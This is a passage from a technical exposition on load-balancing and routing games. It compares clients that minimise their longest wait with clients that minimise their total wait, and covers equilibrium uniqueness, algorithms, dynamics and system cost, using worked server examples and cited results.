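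Binary search then finds $\rho$ among a limited set of possible values. Servers linked by shared clients have equal loads, and those clients send all their work within the linked group, so each load is a whole number divided by the number of servers in some group. With $k$ servers and a total weight of $W$, there are at most $Wk$ candidates, and each flow calculation rules out half of those left. For ten servers and a total weight of 1,000, the search takes about 14 calculations.

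To identify $M$, the algorithm sets $c = \rho$ and removes the capacity limit from one server's pipe at a time. If no more work can flow to that server, it belongs to $M$, since the clients that could supply it have nothing left to send. In the example, A and B can receive more than 1 unit, but C cannot. The flow from each client to each server in $M$ also gives an equilibrium split.

With $n$ clients, the whole procedure takes time of order

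$$n k^2 (n + k)\,\log(Wk).$$

The algorithm runs for at most $k$ rounds, each with about $\log(Wk)$ flow calculations. Each calculation takes time of order $nk(n+k)$, so doubling the numbers of clients and servers multiplies the bound on the total running time by about 16. The algorithm is slow for very large systems but fast enough for server owners to test possible locations.

A server owner cannot work out the server's equilibrium load from the nearby part of the system alone. Anantharam and Salez (2013), in *The densest subgraph problem in sparse random graphs*, illustrate this with clients of weight 1 that can each use two servers. If every server shares a client with each of three others, there are one and a half times as many clients as servers, and every load is 1.5. In a large branching tree where the inner servers also share clients with three others but the outermost share with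 only one, there is one client fewer than there are servers, and every load is just below 1. Yet if the first network has no short loops, a server in the middle of the tree has the same surroundings as a server in the first network, out to a great distance.

For very large random systems, one can predict the loads statistically instead of computing the equilibrium exactly. Anantharam and Salez proved Hajek's conjecture that, when each client can use two servers picked at random, the distribution of loads and the highest load converge to limits that depend only on the number of clients per server. Delgosha and Anantharam extended the analysis to clients that can use more than two servers.

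### No planner can shorten the longest wait

The equilibrium minimises the sum of squared loads, so it also achieves the lowest makespan a planner could, just as with divisible work under a central scheduler. The clients using the most loaded servers cannot use any others, so no division of the work can move their load off those servers.

The same argument gives a formula for that makespan. For any set $T$ of servers, let $K(T)$ be the total weight of the clients that can reach only servers in $T$. Then

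$$\max_j \ell_j = \max_T \frac{K(T)}{|T|}.$$

The highest load in any division is at least as large as each of these ratios. In the equilibrium it equals the largest ratio, which occurs when $T$ is the set of most loaded servers. For clients of weight 1 with two servers each, Anantharam and Salez describe this as Hajek's link between load balancing and a classical problem in graph theory, finding the part of a network with the most connections per node. With server C added, the running example has a captive weight of 2 on A alone, 6 on A and B, and 7 on all three servers. The ratios are 2, 3 and 2.33, so the makespan is 3.

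The result also holds when servers have different waiting functions. Clients on the slowest servers in use may then be able to reach an idle server, but any such server has a wait at least as long even when empty, so sending work there cannot help. In the earlier example where server B has a fixed delay of 1, the clients therefore reach the division with the lowest makespan, not the one with the lowest total.

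### When work passes through several servers

A client's longest wait doesn't depend on how much of its work waits that long, so a tiny change in how it splits its work can change its longest wait a lot. Suppose the client confined to A has weight 10. The flexible client, with weight 4, sends everything to B and waits 4. If it moved just 0.01 units to A, its longest wait would jump to 10.01, close to the 11 it would reach by moving a whole unit. Its total wait would rise only from 16 to 16.02 with the small move, but to 20 with the large one.

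This does no lasting harm as long as each piece of work needs only one server. The client then has a single best reply to the others, and no planner could achieve a shorter makespan than the equilibrium does. Problems arise when work has to pass through several servers in turn, as data does on the links of a network, and the client counts only the slowest. Such models are called bottleneck games. *Bottleneck Links, Variable Demand, and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2011) motivates them by throughput, since the most congested link on a path limits how much data can get through.

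Suppose there are two clients of weight 1 and two servers, X and Y. The first client's work must pass through X and the second's through Y, but each may also pass through the other server. If both clients skip the unnecessary server, each server has load 1. If both take the detour, each server has load 2 and both clients wait twice as long. The detour is still an equilibrium, because neither client can reduce the load on the server it has to use. Skipping the detour for some or all of its work would therefore not shorten its wait.

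If waiting time is $10^{\ell}$ instead of $\ell$, everyone waits 100 instead of 10, and increasing the base can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Banner and Orda proved in *Bottleneck Games in Noncooperative Networks* (2004) that the price of anarchy has no upper limit in these games, whether or not users can split their traffic.

The loads are no longer unique either. *The Price of Anarchy in Networks with Bottleneck Objectives* (Banner and Orda, 2004) gives an example in which a single user splits one unit of traffic between two parallel links, then sends all of it over a third. The third link is always the slowest, so every split between the first two is equally good for the user. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) explains that when tiny users instead minimise the sum of the waits along their path, each link's wait is the same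 in every equilibrium.

Cole and colleagues show that an equilibrium can be very bad even when each link's waiting time equals its load and all traffic has the same start and destination. Take ten parallel links, each joined to the start and the destination by connections with no wait. Ten units of traffic, made up of tiny users, can spread out so that each link carries 1 unit and everyone waits 1. Now add a connection with no wait from the end of each link to the beginning of the next. If all the traffic zigzags through all ten links, each carries 10 units. Every route includes at least one of these links, so no user can bring their longest wait below 10, and the zigzag is an equilibrium. With $k$ links and $k$ units, the longest wait is $k$ times what it needs to be.

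Client size matters here, unlike on separate servers. A single client with all ten units would immediately spread them evenly. Tiny users could do so only by agreement, since none can shorten its wait alone. The even division is also an equilibrium. According to *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games*, networks of tiny users with a common start and destination always have at least one equilibrium with the lowest possible makespan, though the users may not choose it.

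One remedy is to delete the connections that make bad routes possible. The same paper describes a four-node network where removing one link halves the wait in the worst equilibrium. But even when every wait is proportional to load, it is NP-hard to choose links to remove that bring the result within a factor of about $n^{0.121}$ of the best possible in a network of $n$ nodes.

Cole and colleagues instead rule out the bad equilibria by requiring traffic to reach every node along its way, not just the destination, by a route whose slowest link is as fast as possible. The zigzag violates this requirement because users reach the second link after a wait of 10, when they could have gone there directly without waiting. The requirement is realistic because routing protocols that compute shortest paths to every node satisfy it automatically.

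The proof reduces the network to a set of separate servers. Let $L$ be the users' common wait, and mark every node reachable from the start using only links with a wait below $L$. All traffic must cross from the marked nodes to the rest. Under the condition on routes, it crosses exactly once, over links with a wait of exactly $L$, and any unused crossing link has a wait of at least $L$. The crossing links therefore satisfy the equal-waits condition, so by the argument for separate servers, no planner can get the makespan below $L$.

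Another approach is to make clients care slightly about the rest of their route. Banner and Orda showed that all equilibria have the lowest possible makespan if clients who are indifferent between routes choose the one with the fewest bottleneck links. Clients would then leave the zigzag route, which has ten bottlenecks, for a direct route with only one.

*Bottleneck Routing Games with Low Price of Anarchy* (Kannan and Busch, 2010) builds a similar preference into the cost itself, for players who must each keep to a single path. A player's cost is the sum of $2^{C}$ over the links on its path, where $C$ is the number of players on the link. One link carrying 5 players adds 32 to the cost, and four such links add 128. The base-2 logarithms of these are 5 and 7, so the logarithm of the cost stays close to the load on the worst link but rises with the number of heavily loaded links. Under the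 ordinary bottleneck cost, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the length of the longest path. Under the new cost, it grows no faster than the logarithm of that length times the logarithm of the number of links.

A low makespan can still come with a lot of unnecessary waiting when traffic has different starts and destinations. In a second example from Cole and colleagues, scaled here to 12 parallel links, 12 units of traffic spread evenly over the links and wait 1. Another 3 units can take either a separate road with a fixed wait of 4 or a route through all 12 links in turn. They prefer the links as long as the wait on each link is below 4, so all 3 units use them and raise the load on each link to 4. Their longest wait is the same as it would have been on the separate road, but the other 12 units now wait 4 instead of 1.

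## Computing the equilibrium when clients minimise their total wait

In the running example, clients that minimise their longest wait leave both servers with a load of 3. The flexible client, of weight 4, sends 1 unit to A and 3 to B, so its total wait is 12. A client that cares about the total can lower it by moving half a unit from B to A, which raises the wait on A to 3.5 and reduces the wait on B to 2.5. The client then has 1.5 units that wait 3.5 and 2.5 units that wait 2.5, a total of 11.5. The smaller part of its work waits longer so that the larger part can finish sooner.

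### Load plus own share

When a total-wait client adds work to a server, the new work has to wait, and it also delays the work that the client already has there. Call the amount that a client sends to a server its share of that server's load. If client $i$ moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ from server $p$ to server $q$, its total wait changes by

$$\varepsilon\big[(\ell_q + x_{iq}) - (\ell_p + x_{ip})\big] + 2\varepsilon^2.$$

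The loads account for the wait of the work that moves. The shares account for the client's other work, which now waits longer on $q$ and less on $p$. For small $\varepsilon$ the last term is negligible, so the move pays whenever load plus own share is lower on $q$ than on $p$. At an equilibrium, therefore,

$$x_{ij} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_j + x_{ij} \le \ell_k + x_{ik} \quad\text{for every server } k \text{ that client } i \text{ can reach}.$$

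Krogmann and colleagues prove this condition for their location model. It is also sufficient, because a client's total wait is a convex function of its own split. If no small change improves a split, no other split is better.

If the flexible client sends $x$ to A, the server's load plus the client's own share is $(2+x)+x$ on A and $(4-x)+(4-x)$ on B. These sums both equal 5 at $x = 1.5$, where the load is 3.5 on A and 2.5 on B.

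Call this common value the client's level, $\lambda_i$. The condition then says that

$$x_{ij} = \max(0,\; \lambda_i - \ell_j),$$

so once the loads are known, one number per client fixes its whole split. If two clients can reach the same servers, the heavier one has the higher level. It sends more work than the lighter one to every server it uses, and it may use slow servers that the lighter one avoids. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, proved this ordering for a wide class of waiting functions, provided that all users face the same ones.

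A total-wait client also uses servers that a longest-wait client of the same weight would not. In the earlier case where the client confined to A has weight 5, a longest-wait client of weight 4 sends everything to B. A total-wait client sends 0.75 units to A, although the wait is 5.75 there and only 3.25 on B. Its total wait is 14.875, compared with 16 if it used B alone.

When server $j$ has its own waiting function $d_j$, the client compares

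$$d_j(\ell_j) + x_{ij}\,d_j'(\ell_j),$$

where $d_j'$ is the slope, the rate at which the wait rises with load. Economists call this the marginal cost, the cost to the client of one more small unit of work. A longest-wait client looks only at the first term. A planner who minimises the total wait would replace $x_{ij}$ with the whole load $\ell_j$, to count the delay to everyone's work.

Because of the slope, large and small clients can prefer different servers. Orda and colleagues give an example with two links. The second link's wait is about half the first's but rises more steeply. A client with 9.53 units of traffic sends all of it over the second link. A client with 290 units sends 200 over the first link and only 90 over the second, because adding more to the second would delay the large amount it already sends there.

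### Many small clients

Suppose the flexible client breaks up into $n$ independent clients of weight $4/n$, each minimising its own total wait. Let $X$ be the amount they send to A between them. Each has a share of $X/n$ there, so the equilibrium condition is

$$2 + X + \frac{X}{n} = (4 - X) + \frac{4 - X}{n}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad X = 1 + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The loads are $3 + \frac{1}{n+1}$ on A and $3 - \frac{1}{n+1}$ on B, and the gap between them is $2/(n+1)$.

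| Number of clients | Load on A | Load on B | Gap | Their combined total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 11.625 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 11.82 |
| 99 | 3.01 | 2.99 | 0.02 | 11.98 |

A small client has little work of its own to delay, so its marginal cost almost equals the wait. Many small total-wait clients therefore produce nearly the same loads as one longest-wait client with their combined weight. Acting separately also raises their combined total wait towards 12, because each client ignores the delay it causes the others.

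The number of clients matters in the same way when there is a fixed delay. In the earlier example with 2 units of work and a fixed delay of 1 on B, a single client minimising its total wait sends 1.25 units to A, the same amount as a planner minimising the total. Two equal clients send 1.33 units to A between them, and three send 1.375. As the number of clients grows, the amount approaches 1.5, which is what clients minimising their longest wait send between them, whatever their size.

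Haurie and Marcotte proved in 1985 that as clients keep splitting into equal parts, their equilibria approach the Wardrop equilibrium. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) bounds how fast this happens on parallel links, where clients may also have different options. If the slopes of the waiting functions stay between two positive bounds, and the clients' options match those of the infinitely small users they stand for, the squared distance between the clients' equilibrium loads and the Wardrop loads is at most a constant times the size of the largest client. Cutting that size by a factor of 100 cuts the guaranteed limit on the distance by a factor of 10. In the running example, the distance shrinks faster, almost in proportion to client size.

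### The two functions that clients minimise

Longest-wait clients reach the loads that minimise the sum of squared loads, and half that sum serves just as well. When waiting time equals load, total-wait clients minimise a similar function with one more term:

$$\text{longest wait: } \tfrac12\sum_j \ell_j^2, \qquad\qquad \text{total wait: } \tfrac12\sum_j \ell_j^2 + \tfrac12\sum_j\sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

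As $x_{ij}$ increases, the first function rises at the rate $\ell_j$ and the second at the rate $\ell_j + x_{ij}$, which are the two quantities that the clients compare. Both functions are convex, so a state that passes the equilibrium test for every client is a minimum.

A client minimises the extra term by dividing its work evenly among its servers. In the running example, the first term is lowest when the flexible client sends 1 unit to A, the second when it sends 2, and their sum when it sends 1.5.

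The extra term can change the splits without changing the loads. In the earlier example of two clients of weight 2 that can use the same two servers, any splits that equalise the loads are an equilibrium for longest-wait clients. If total-wait clients started with one server each, both would have a total wait of 4, and either could cut its own to 3.5 by moving half a unit to the other's server. Their only equilibrium is for both to split evenly, which gives each a total wait of 4, the same as when they used separate servers.

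If there is only one client, its share on each server is that server's whole load, so the second function becomes $\sum_j \ell_j^2$, the planner's total. With many clients, the extra term is at most half the largest weight times the total work. This term goes to zero as the clients get smaller, which explains the limit in the table.

If one client changes its split while the others keep theirs, the second function changes by exactly as much as that client's total wait. For example, when the flexible client increases its work on A from 1 unit to 1.5, the function falls from 16 to 15.5 and the client's total wait falls from 12 to 11.5. Game theorists call such a function an exact potential.

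A potential also exists when waits are affine, meaning a slope times the load plus a constant. If server $j$ has slope $a_j$ for everyone and client $i$ has a fixed delay $b_{ij}$ on the way there, the function becomes

$$\sum_j \frac{a_j}{2}\Big(\ell_j^2 + \sum_i x_{ij}^2\Big) + \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

This form covers the network delays in Skowron and Rzadca's model of organisations that exchange requests.

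The method fails when the waiting functions are curved. If the wait is the square of the load, client $i$'s marginal cost on a server is $\ell^2 + 2\ell x_i$. A little more work from client $k$ raises it at the rate $2\ell + 2x_i$, while a little more work from $i$ raises $k$'s marginal cost at the rate $2\ell + 2x_k$. A potential requires these rates to be equal, but they differ whenever the clients have different shares. Harks notes that even quadratic waits rule out a potential in general. For clients who minimise their longest wait, the areas under the waiting functions give a potential whatever the functions' shape.

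### One equilibrium on separate servers

An equilibrium exists even without a potential function. Orda and colleagues prove this with a fixed-point theorem, which applies because each client's total wait is a convex function of its own split. They also prove that the equilibrium on parallel links is unique if waiting times are strictly increasing and convex. Each client's split is then unique, whereas with longest-wait clients only the loads are.

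A short proof compares two supposed equilibria, I and II. If their loads differ, some servers have a lower load in I than in II, and some client sends less work to this group of servers in I. That client must send less to some server $p$ in the group and more to some server $q$ outside it. Write $m_p$ and $m_q$ for its marginal costs there. Both its share and the load on $p$ are lower in I, so $m_p$ is lower in I too. On $q$ its share is higher in I and the load is at least as high, so $m_q$ is higher in I. Hence

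$$m_p(\text{I}) < m_p(\text{II}) \le m_q(\text{II}) < m_q(\text{I}) \le m_p(\text{I}).$$

The second step holds because the client uses $p$ in II, and the last because it uses $q$ in I. The chain makes a number less than itself, which is impossible, so the loads must be the same in both equilibria. If the loads are the same but some client's shares differ, the same chain gives a contradiction when applied to a server where the client's share is lower in I and another where it is higher.

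The proof does not rely on comparing one client's waiting function with another's, so uniqueness holds even if the same server is slow for one client and fast for another. However, the proof requires strictly increasing waits. If two servers have the same constant wait, any division of work between them is an equilibrium.

### Finding the exact split

If all clients face the same affine waits, a standard convex solver can approximate the equilibrium by minimising the potential. In *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, Harks and Timmermans (2016) credit this method to Cominetti and colleagues and give an algorithm that finds the exact equilibrium in polynomial time, even when each client has its own slope and constant for each server.

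The hard part is finding which servers each client uses. Once those are known, the shares follow from a set of linear equations. For each client, one equation makes its shares add up to its weight, and the others make its marginal cost the same on every server it uses.

The extended example adds a third server C and a client of weight 1 that can use B or C. If we wrongly assume that this client uses both, the equations give $-2/15$ of a unit as the amount it sends to B. If we assume that it uses only C, the equations give loads of 3.5, 2.5 and 1, which pass the test. Trying every combination is infeasible in larger systems, since ten clients that can each use ten servers have about $10^{30}$ combinations.

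Harks and Timmermans instead make the clients divide their work into packets of equal size. They prove that with $m$ servers and packets of size $k$, every load at a packet equilibrium is within $mk$ of its value in the true equilibrium, and every share is within $m^2k$. They also compute a positive lower bound on the non-zero shares in the true equilibrium. If the packets are small enough compared with that bound, a share below $m^2k$ in the packet game must be zero in the true equilibrium, and any other share must be positive.

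These packets can be very small. For two clients of weights 4 and 2 that can both use two servers whose waits equal their loads, the formula gives a packet size of 1/524,288, so the larger client has more than two million packets. The algorithm therefore starts with packets bigger than any client's weight and repeatedly halves them, which takes about 22 rounds in this example. After each halving, it moves single packets until no client can gain from another move, then adds any work that did not fit into the larger packets. The equilibria for successive packet sizes are close together, which limits the number of moves.

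In the running example, packets of size 1 give two equilibria. The flexible client can send 1 or 2 units to A, with a total wait of 12 either way. Packets of size 0.5 give the true split.

With $n$ clients, the packet stage takes time of order

$$n^2 m^{14}\log(\delta/k),$$

where $\delta$ is an upper bound on the clients' weights. Doubling the number of servers multiplies this bound by more than 16,000. The result mainly shows that no exponential search is necessary. Krogmann and colleagues rely on it in their location model, where server owners have to predict what clients will do.

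Exact answers of this kind require affine waits. Suppose a single client of weight 1 can use a server whose wait is the square of its load and another whose wait is always 1. It sends $1/\sqrt{3}$ to the first, which is irrational and so can't be the unique solution of linear equations with rational coefficients. For general convex waits, *Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs* (2018) reported that no efficient algorithm was known even for approximate equilibria. The paper's packet method finds approximate equilibria in pseudo-polynomial time, so its running time grows with the size of the numbers in the input, not just with their number of digits.

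### Clients with caps on their choices

Real clients may face limits other than which servers they can reach. A company might want at most half its work in one region. Many such limits fit a structure called a polymatroid, in which client $i$ has a cap $\rho_i(T)$ on the total work it sends to each set $T$ of servers. Adding servers to a set never lowers its cap, and adding a given server raises the cap of a set by no more than it raises the cap of any smaller set inside it. For a client limited only by which servers it can reach, the cap is its full weight for any set that contains a reachable server, and zero for other sets.

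If the flexible client may send at most 2 of its 4 units to B, it sends 2 to each server. Load plus own share is then 6 on A and 4 on B. Moving more work to B would reduce the client's total wait, but the cap prevents it, so this split is an equilibrium.

Harks proved in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (November 2026) that the equilibrium is unique for all polymatroid choices when waits are strictly increasing and convex. This settled a question he and Timmermans had left open. The proof again works by comparing two supposed equilibria and looking for a change that a client could make in one and reverse in the other.

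On separate servers, such a change moves work from one server to another. Under polymatroid caps, several servers may have to change at once. Harks illustrates this with the six possible links between four points, where a client needs three links that connect all the points. He gives two such sets for which no exchange of one link works in both directions, but an exchange of two links does. A theorem about these exchanges guarantees that a suitable change always exists, and comparing marginal costs then gives the same contradiction as before.

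The same paper extends the packet algorithm to whole-number caps and affine waits, where the algorithm still finds the exact equilibrium in polynomial time. A cap of 1 on a set of servers rules out every packet larger than 1, so Harks rounds the caps up to multiples of the packet size and adds a correction that preserves the polymatroid structure. As the packets shrink, the rounded caps return to the true ones.

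### Where uniqueness and computation fail

The guarantees weaken when work has to pass through several servers in turn, as on a network. A client then adds up its marginal costs along each route. Orda and colleagues found a four-node network with two clients and more than one equilibrium. They also proved uniqueness on any network if all clients have the same start, destination, amount of traffic and cost functions. Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing*, characterised the network shapes that ensure uniqueness when all traffic has a common start and destination.

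In July 2026 Harks worked out which waiting functions guarantee uniqueness whatever the clients' options are. With $n$ clients, the wait $d$ must satisfy

$$\ell\,d''(\ell) \;\le\; \frac{2(n+1)}{n-1}\,d'(\ell)$$

at every load $\ell$, where $d''$ is the rate at which the slope itself increases. In addition, $d(\ell) + \ell\,d'(\ell)$, the marginal cost for a client that is alone on the server, must be strictly increasing.

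The number on the right comes from one change on a single server. Suppose there are three clients and one of them has the whole load $\ell$. It withdraws a small amount $\varepsilon$ and the other two each add $\varepsilon$, so the load rises by $\varepsilon$. This raises the marginal cost of each of the other two by $2d'\varepsilon$, half from the higher load and half from its own larger share, which discourages it from adding more. For the first client, these two effects cancel, because its share fell by as much as the load rose. But the steeper slope applies to all its remaining work, so its marginal cost still rises by $\ell d''\varepsilon$, which encourages it to withdraw further. If $\ell d''$ is greater than $4d'$, this incentive outweighs the other two clients' combined incentive to stop adding. The formula also gives a limit of 4 for three clients.

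If the wait is $\ell^k$, then $\ell d''/d' = k-1$ at every load, so the condition limits the exponent $k$.

| Number of clients | Limit on $\ell d''/d'$ | Highest whole power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3 |
| any number | 2 | 3 |

Some of these limits had appeared before. Orda and colleagues showed in 1993 that two users have a unique equilibrium for polynomial waits up to degree 7, and that their method stops working at degree 8. In *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, Altman, Başar and colleagues proved uniqueness for a class of polynomial waits from road traffic models. According to Harks, their result holds for any number of users when the wait is a constant plus a power no higher than the third.

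Harks also proved that the condition cannot be relaxed. If a waiting function violates it, then even among networks without directed cycles, some game with scaled and shifted copies of that function as its waits has more than one equilibrium. For three clients, he constructs such a game with waits of degree 6, the lowest degree at which this can happen for polynomials with no negative coefficients. A system designer who doesn't know the clients' options can therefore guarantee a single equilibrium only by using waits that meet the condition. On separate servers or under polymatroid caps, convex waits are enough.

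Equilibria are also harder to compute on networks. If all users face the same affine waits, the potential still exists and convex optimisation approximates the equilibrium. If each user has its own affine waits, Klimm and Warode proved in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018) that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for finding an equilibrium of any two-player game given as a table of payoffs. On separate servers with the same kind of affine waits, Harks and Timmermans's algorithm finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

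### Whether clients find the equilibrium themselves

Clients could reach the equilibrium without central computation if they kept adjusting their splits. When waits are affine with shared slopes and the clients take turns, each improvement lowers the potential. Orda and colleagues proved that two users taking turns on two links also converge for more general waits. If one user puts more traffic on a link, the other's best reply puts no more there than before, and from then on each user's traffic on each link moves in only one direction. They note that the proof does not easily extend to more users or links.

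Clients that all respond at once can overshoot the equilibrium. Suppose four clients of weight 1 share two identical servers, and each sends 0.6 to A. Each client's best reply to the others is to send 0.35 to A. If all four switch together, A becomes the less loaded server, and the best reply becomes 0.725. The swings grow each time, even though the clients started close to the equilibrium, where each sends 0.5 to A.

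Harks studies clients that move gradually. Each client uses its current marginal costs to work out which split would be the lowest-cost one if those costs stayed fixed, and continuously shifts its work towards that split. This process is called Frank–Wolfe dynamics, after an optimisation method. If the waits satisfy the curvature limit, the clients' splits approach the set of equilibria from any starting point.

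The cheapest split can jump abruptly when marginal costs change slightly, so Harks also studies a smoother version. Clients add a penalty of $\eta/2$ times the sum of their squared shares when choosing where to head. The process can then settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, the flexible client ends up sending

$$x = \frac{6 + 4\eta}{4 + 2\eta}$$

to A. This is close to 1.5 when $\eta$ is small, but it is 1.67 when $\eta = 1$ and approaches an even split as $\eta$ grows.

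For the smoother version, the curvature limit is both necessary and sufficient for stability across all possible sets of options. Harks gives an example with three clients and three servers whose waits are a constant plus $\ell^6/6$. At the resting point, each client has a share of 0.98 on its own server and 0.01 on each of the others. A client can only trade work on its own server for the same amount on each of the other two, as when traffic leaves a direct link for a two-link detour. If all three clients start with slightly more or slightly less work on their own servers than at the resting point, they drift further away from it.

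Harks proved that, on parallel links, any resting point where every client uses every link is stable under the smoother dynamics, even if the waits exceed the curvature limit. Clients that start close enough to such a point converge to it exponentially fast, but the result does not guarantee that clients starting far away will reach it.

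## Measuring which client objective costs the system more

In the running example, clients that minimise their longest wait put a load of 3 on each server. The system's total wait is then $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$ and its longest wait is 3, and a planner could not lower either. When the flexible client minimises its total wait instead, the loads are 3.5 on A and 2.5 on B. The system's total wait rises to 18.5 and its longest wait to 3.5.

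The system's total is therefore higher when a client cares about its own total than when it ignores it. The flexible client lowers its own total by half a unit, but the total of the captive client, which can use only A, rises from 6 to 7.

### Why longest-wait clients reach the best total

When waiting time equals load, the planner's marginal cost on each server is twice the wait there, so the server with the shortest wait also has the lowest marginal cost. A client that minimizes its longest wait looks for servers with short waits, so it unintentionally makes the same choice as the planner.

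A total-wait client's marginal cost on a server is the server's load plus the client's own work there. When both loads are 3, the flexible client owns one of the three units on A and all three on B, so its marginal cost is 4 on A and 6 on B. The planner's marginal cost is 6 on both. The client's is lower on A only because most of the delay it adds there falls on someone else.

Clients that minimize their longest wait still reach the lowest total wait when servers differ in speed, provided the wait on each server $j$ has the form $r_j\ell^b$, where $\ell$ is the server's load and the power $b$ is the same on every server. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) cites a 1969 result by Dafermos and Sparrow for this case. The result holds because the planner's marginal cost, which is the increase in total wait per unit of added load, is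 $b+1$ times the wait on every server.

Cominetti and colleagues use three servers to illustrate the loss when clients minimise their total waits instead of their longest waits. A client of weight 2 has a private server whose wait equals its load, and a client of weight 3 has a private server whose wait is twice its load. They share a third server, whose wait equals its load. If both clients minimise their longest waits, every unit of work waits 2 and the system's total wait is 10. If they minimise their total waits, the first client moves about half a unit to the shared server because part of the resulting delay falls on the second client. The second client withdraws only about a tenth of a unit in response, so the shared server's load rises from 2 to 2.43 and the system's total wait rises to about 10.48. In a more carefully constructed example, still with waits proportional to load, the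 loss is 17 percent.

In the two-server running example, the loss depends on the captive client's weight. When that weight is 5, as in the earlier case, the flexible client puts 0.75 units on A, which raises the system's total by 6.4 percent, from 41 to 43.6. The loss peaks at 6.6 percent, when the captive client is about 1.13 times as heavy as the flexible one. When the captive client is at least twice as heavy, A is so slow that the flexible client stays on B under either objective.

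### Fixed delays reverse the ranking

The ranking changes in the earlier example with a fixed delay, where a single client of weight 2 can use server A, with wait $x$ at load $x$, and server B, with wait $x+1$. A client that minimizes its longest wait sends 1.5 units to A and 0.5 to B, for a total wait of 3.

At this division, adding work raises the total wait at a rate of $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$ per unit on A but only $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ on B, because most of the wait on B is a fixed delay that extra work does not lengthen. Moving a quarter of a unit from A to B makes the two rates equal and lowers the total wait to 2.875, though the work on B now waits 1.75. A total-wait client makes this move because it owns all the work and so bears all the delay it causes.

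A client that minimizes its total wait instead of its longest wait can save 4 percent of the total while lengthening the longest wait by a sixth. A smaller saving can come with a much larger increase. Suppose a client of weight 1 can use one server whose wait equals its load and another whose wait is always 1.8. A longest-wait client uses only the first server, so its longest wait and its total are both 1. A total-wait client sends a tenth of its work to the other server, which cuts its total to 0.99 but raises its longest wait to 1.8.

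If waits are affine and every client can reach every server, the longest wait is at most twice the planner's best makespan. A client's marginal cost on a server is between one and two times the wait there, so no client uses a server whose wait is more than double the wait on another. The shortest wait is no longer than the planner's best makespan, because the planner has the same amount of work to place and so must give at least one server it uses no less load than the clients did.

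The number of clients also has opposite effects in the two examples. In the table, several equal clients share the flexible client's work in the running example and all the work in the fixed-delay example.

| Clients | Running example: total | Running example: longest wait | Fixed delay: total | Fixed delay: longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 total-wait client | 18.5 | 3.5 | 2.875 | 1.75 |
| 2 total-wait clients | 18.22 | 3.33 | 2.889 | 1.67 |
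| 3 total-wait clients | 18.13 | 3.25 | 2.906 | 1.63 |
| 9 total-wait clients | 18.02 | 3.1 | 2.955 | 1.55 |
| Longest-wait clients, any number | 18 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Splitting the work among more clients shortens the longest wait in both cases. It lowers the system's total in the running example, where small clients gain less from crowding the captive client's server. It raises the total with the fixed delay, because each client ignores more of the delay on A.

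### When every client has the same options

The fixed-delay example follows a general rule. If all clients can reach the same separate servers, and waits are convex in load and never fall as load rises, the system's total wait is never higher when clients minimize their own total wait than when they minimize their own longest wait.

For $n$ clients of equal weight, Cominetti and colleagues prove this by showing that the equilibrium loads minimise

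$$\sum_j \ell_j\,d_j(\ell_j) \;+\; (n-1)\sum_j \int_0^{\ell_j} d_j(z)\,dz.$$

The sum on the left is the planner's total, and the sum of areas on the right is the function that longest-wait clients minimise. If total-wait clients had a higher total than longest-wait clients, their loads would be worse on the left-hand sum and no better on the right-hand one, so those loads could not be at the minimum. With one client, only the planner's total remains. Each additional client puts more weight on the areas, so the system's total stays the same or rises.

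Clients of unequal weight need a different proof. In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010) study the system's total wait when each client minimizes its own total wait, divided by the system's total wait when the same work belongs to countless tiny users. On separate servers, tiny users produce the same loads as clients that minimize their longest wait. Hayrapetyan and colleagues, who named this ratio the price of collusion, had shown that it never exceeds 1 on parallel links. Bhaskar and colleagues extended the result to networks built by joining links end to end or side by side, provided that all traffic has the same start and destination.

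For affine waits, the proof starts with equal clients and moves weight from smaller clients to larger ones until every client has its actual weight. The system's total never rises during this process. The main step is that a small change in one client's weight does not affect the splits of any lighter clients. In the fixed-delay example, two clients of weight 1 send a combined 1.33 units to A, and clients of weights 1.5 and 0.5 produce the same loads. Once the smaller client's weight falls below 1/3, it stops using B and the system's total starts to fall. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the total is 2.88, close to the 2.875 for a single client.

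### When others move into the space

Captive clients break the rule in the running example. Cominetti and colleagues found another case that breaks it, in which the client minimizing total wait also harms itself. A crowd of tiny clients with a combined weight of 1 can use either a shared server, whose wait equals its load, or their own server, which has a constant wait of 1.9. One large client, also of weight 1, can use the shared server or a private one with a constant wait of 2.8.

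If the large client minimises its longest wait, it puts everything on the shared server. Tiny clients join it there until they have added 0.9 units of work and the wait reaches 1.9. All the work then waits 1.9, and the system's total is 3.8.

A total-wait client in the same position would move a little work to its private server so that the rest could finish sooner. But as soon as the wait on the shared server drops, more tiny clients arrive and bring it back to 1.9. At equilibrium, the large client has moved a tenth of its work from a wait of 1.9 to a wait of 2.8, and the rest still waits 1.9. Its total rises from 1.9 to 1.99, and the system's total rises from 3.8 to 3.89. A planner would keep all the tiny clients on their own server, for a system total of 2.9.

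The large client would have a lower total if it could commit to the shared server. It cannot commit in a Nash equilibrium, where each client responds to the others' current choices. When the tiny clients have 0.9 units of work on the shared server, the large client's best response is to withdraw 0.05 units.

### Limits on the system's total

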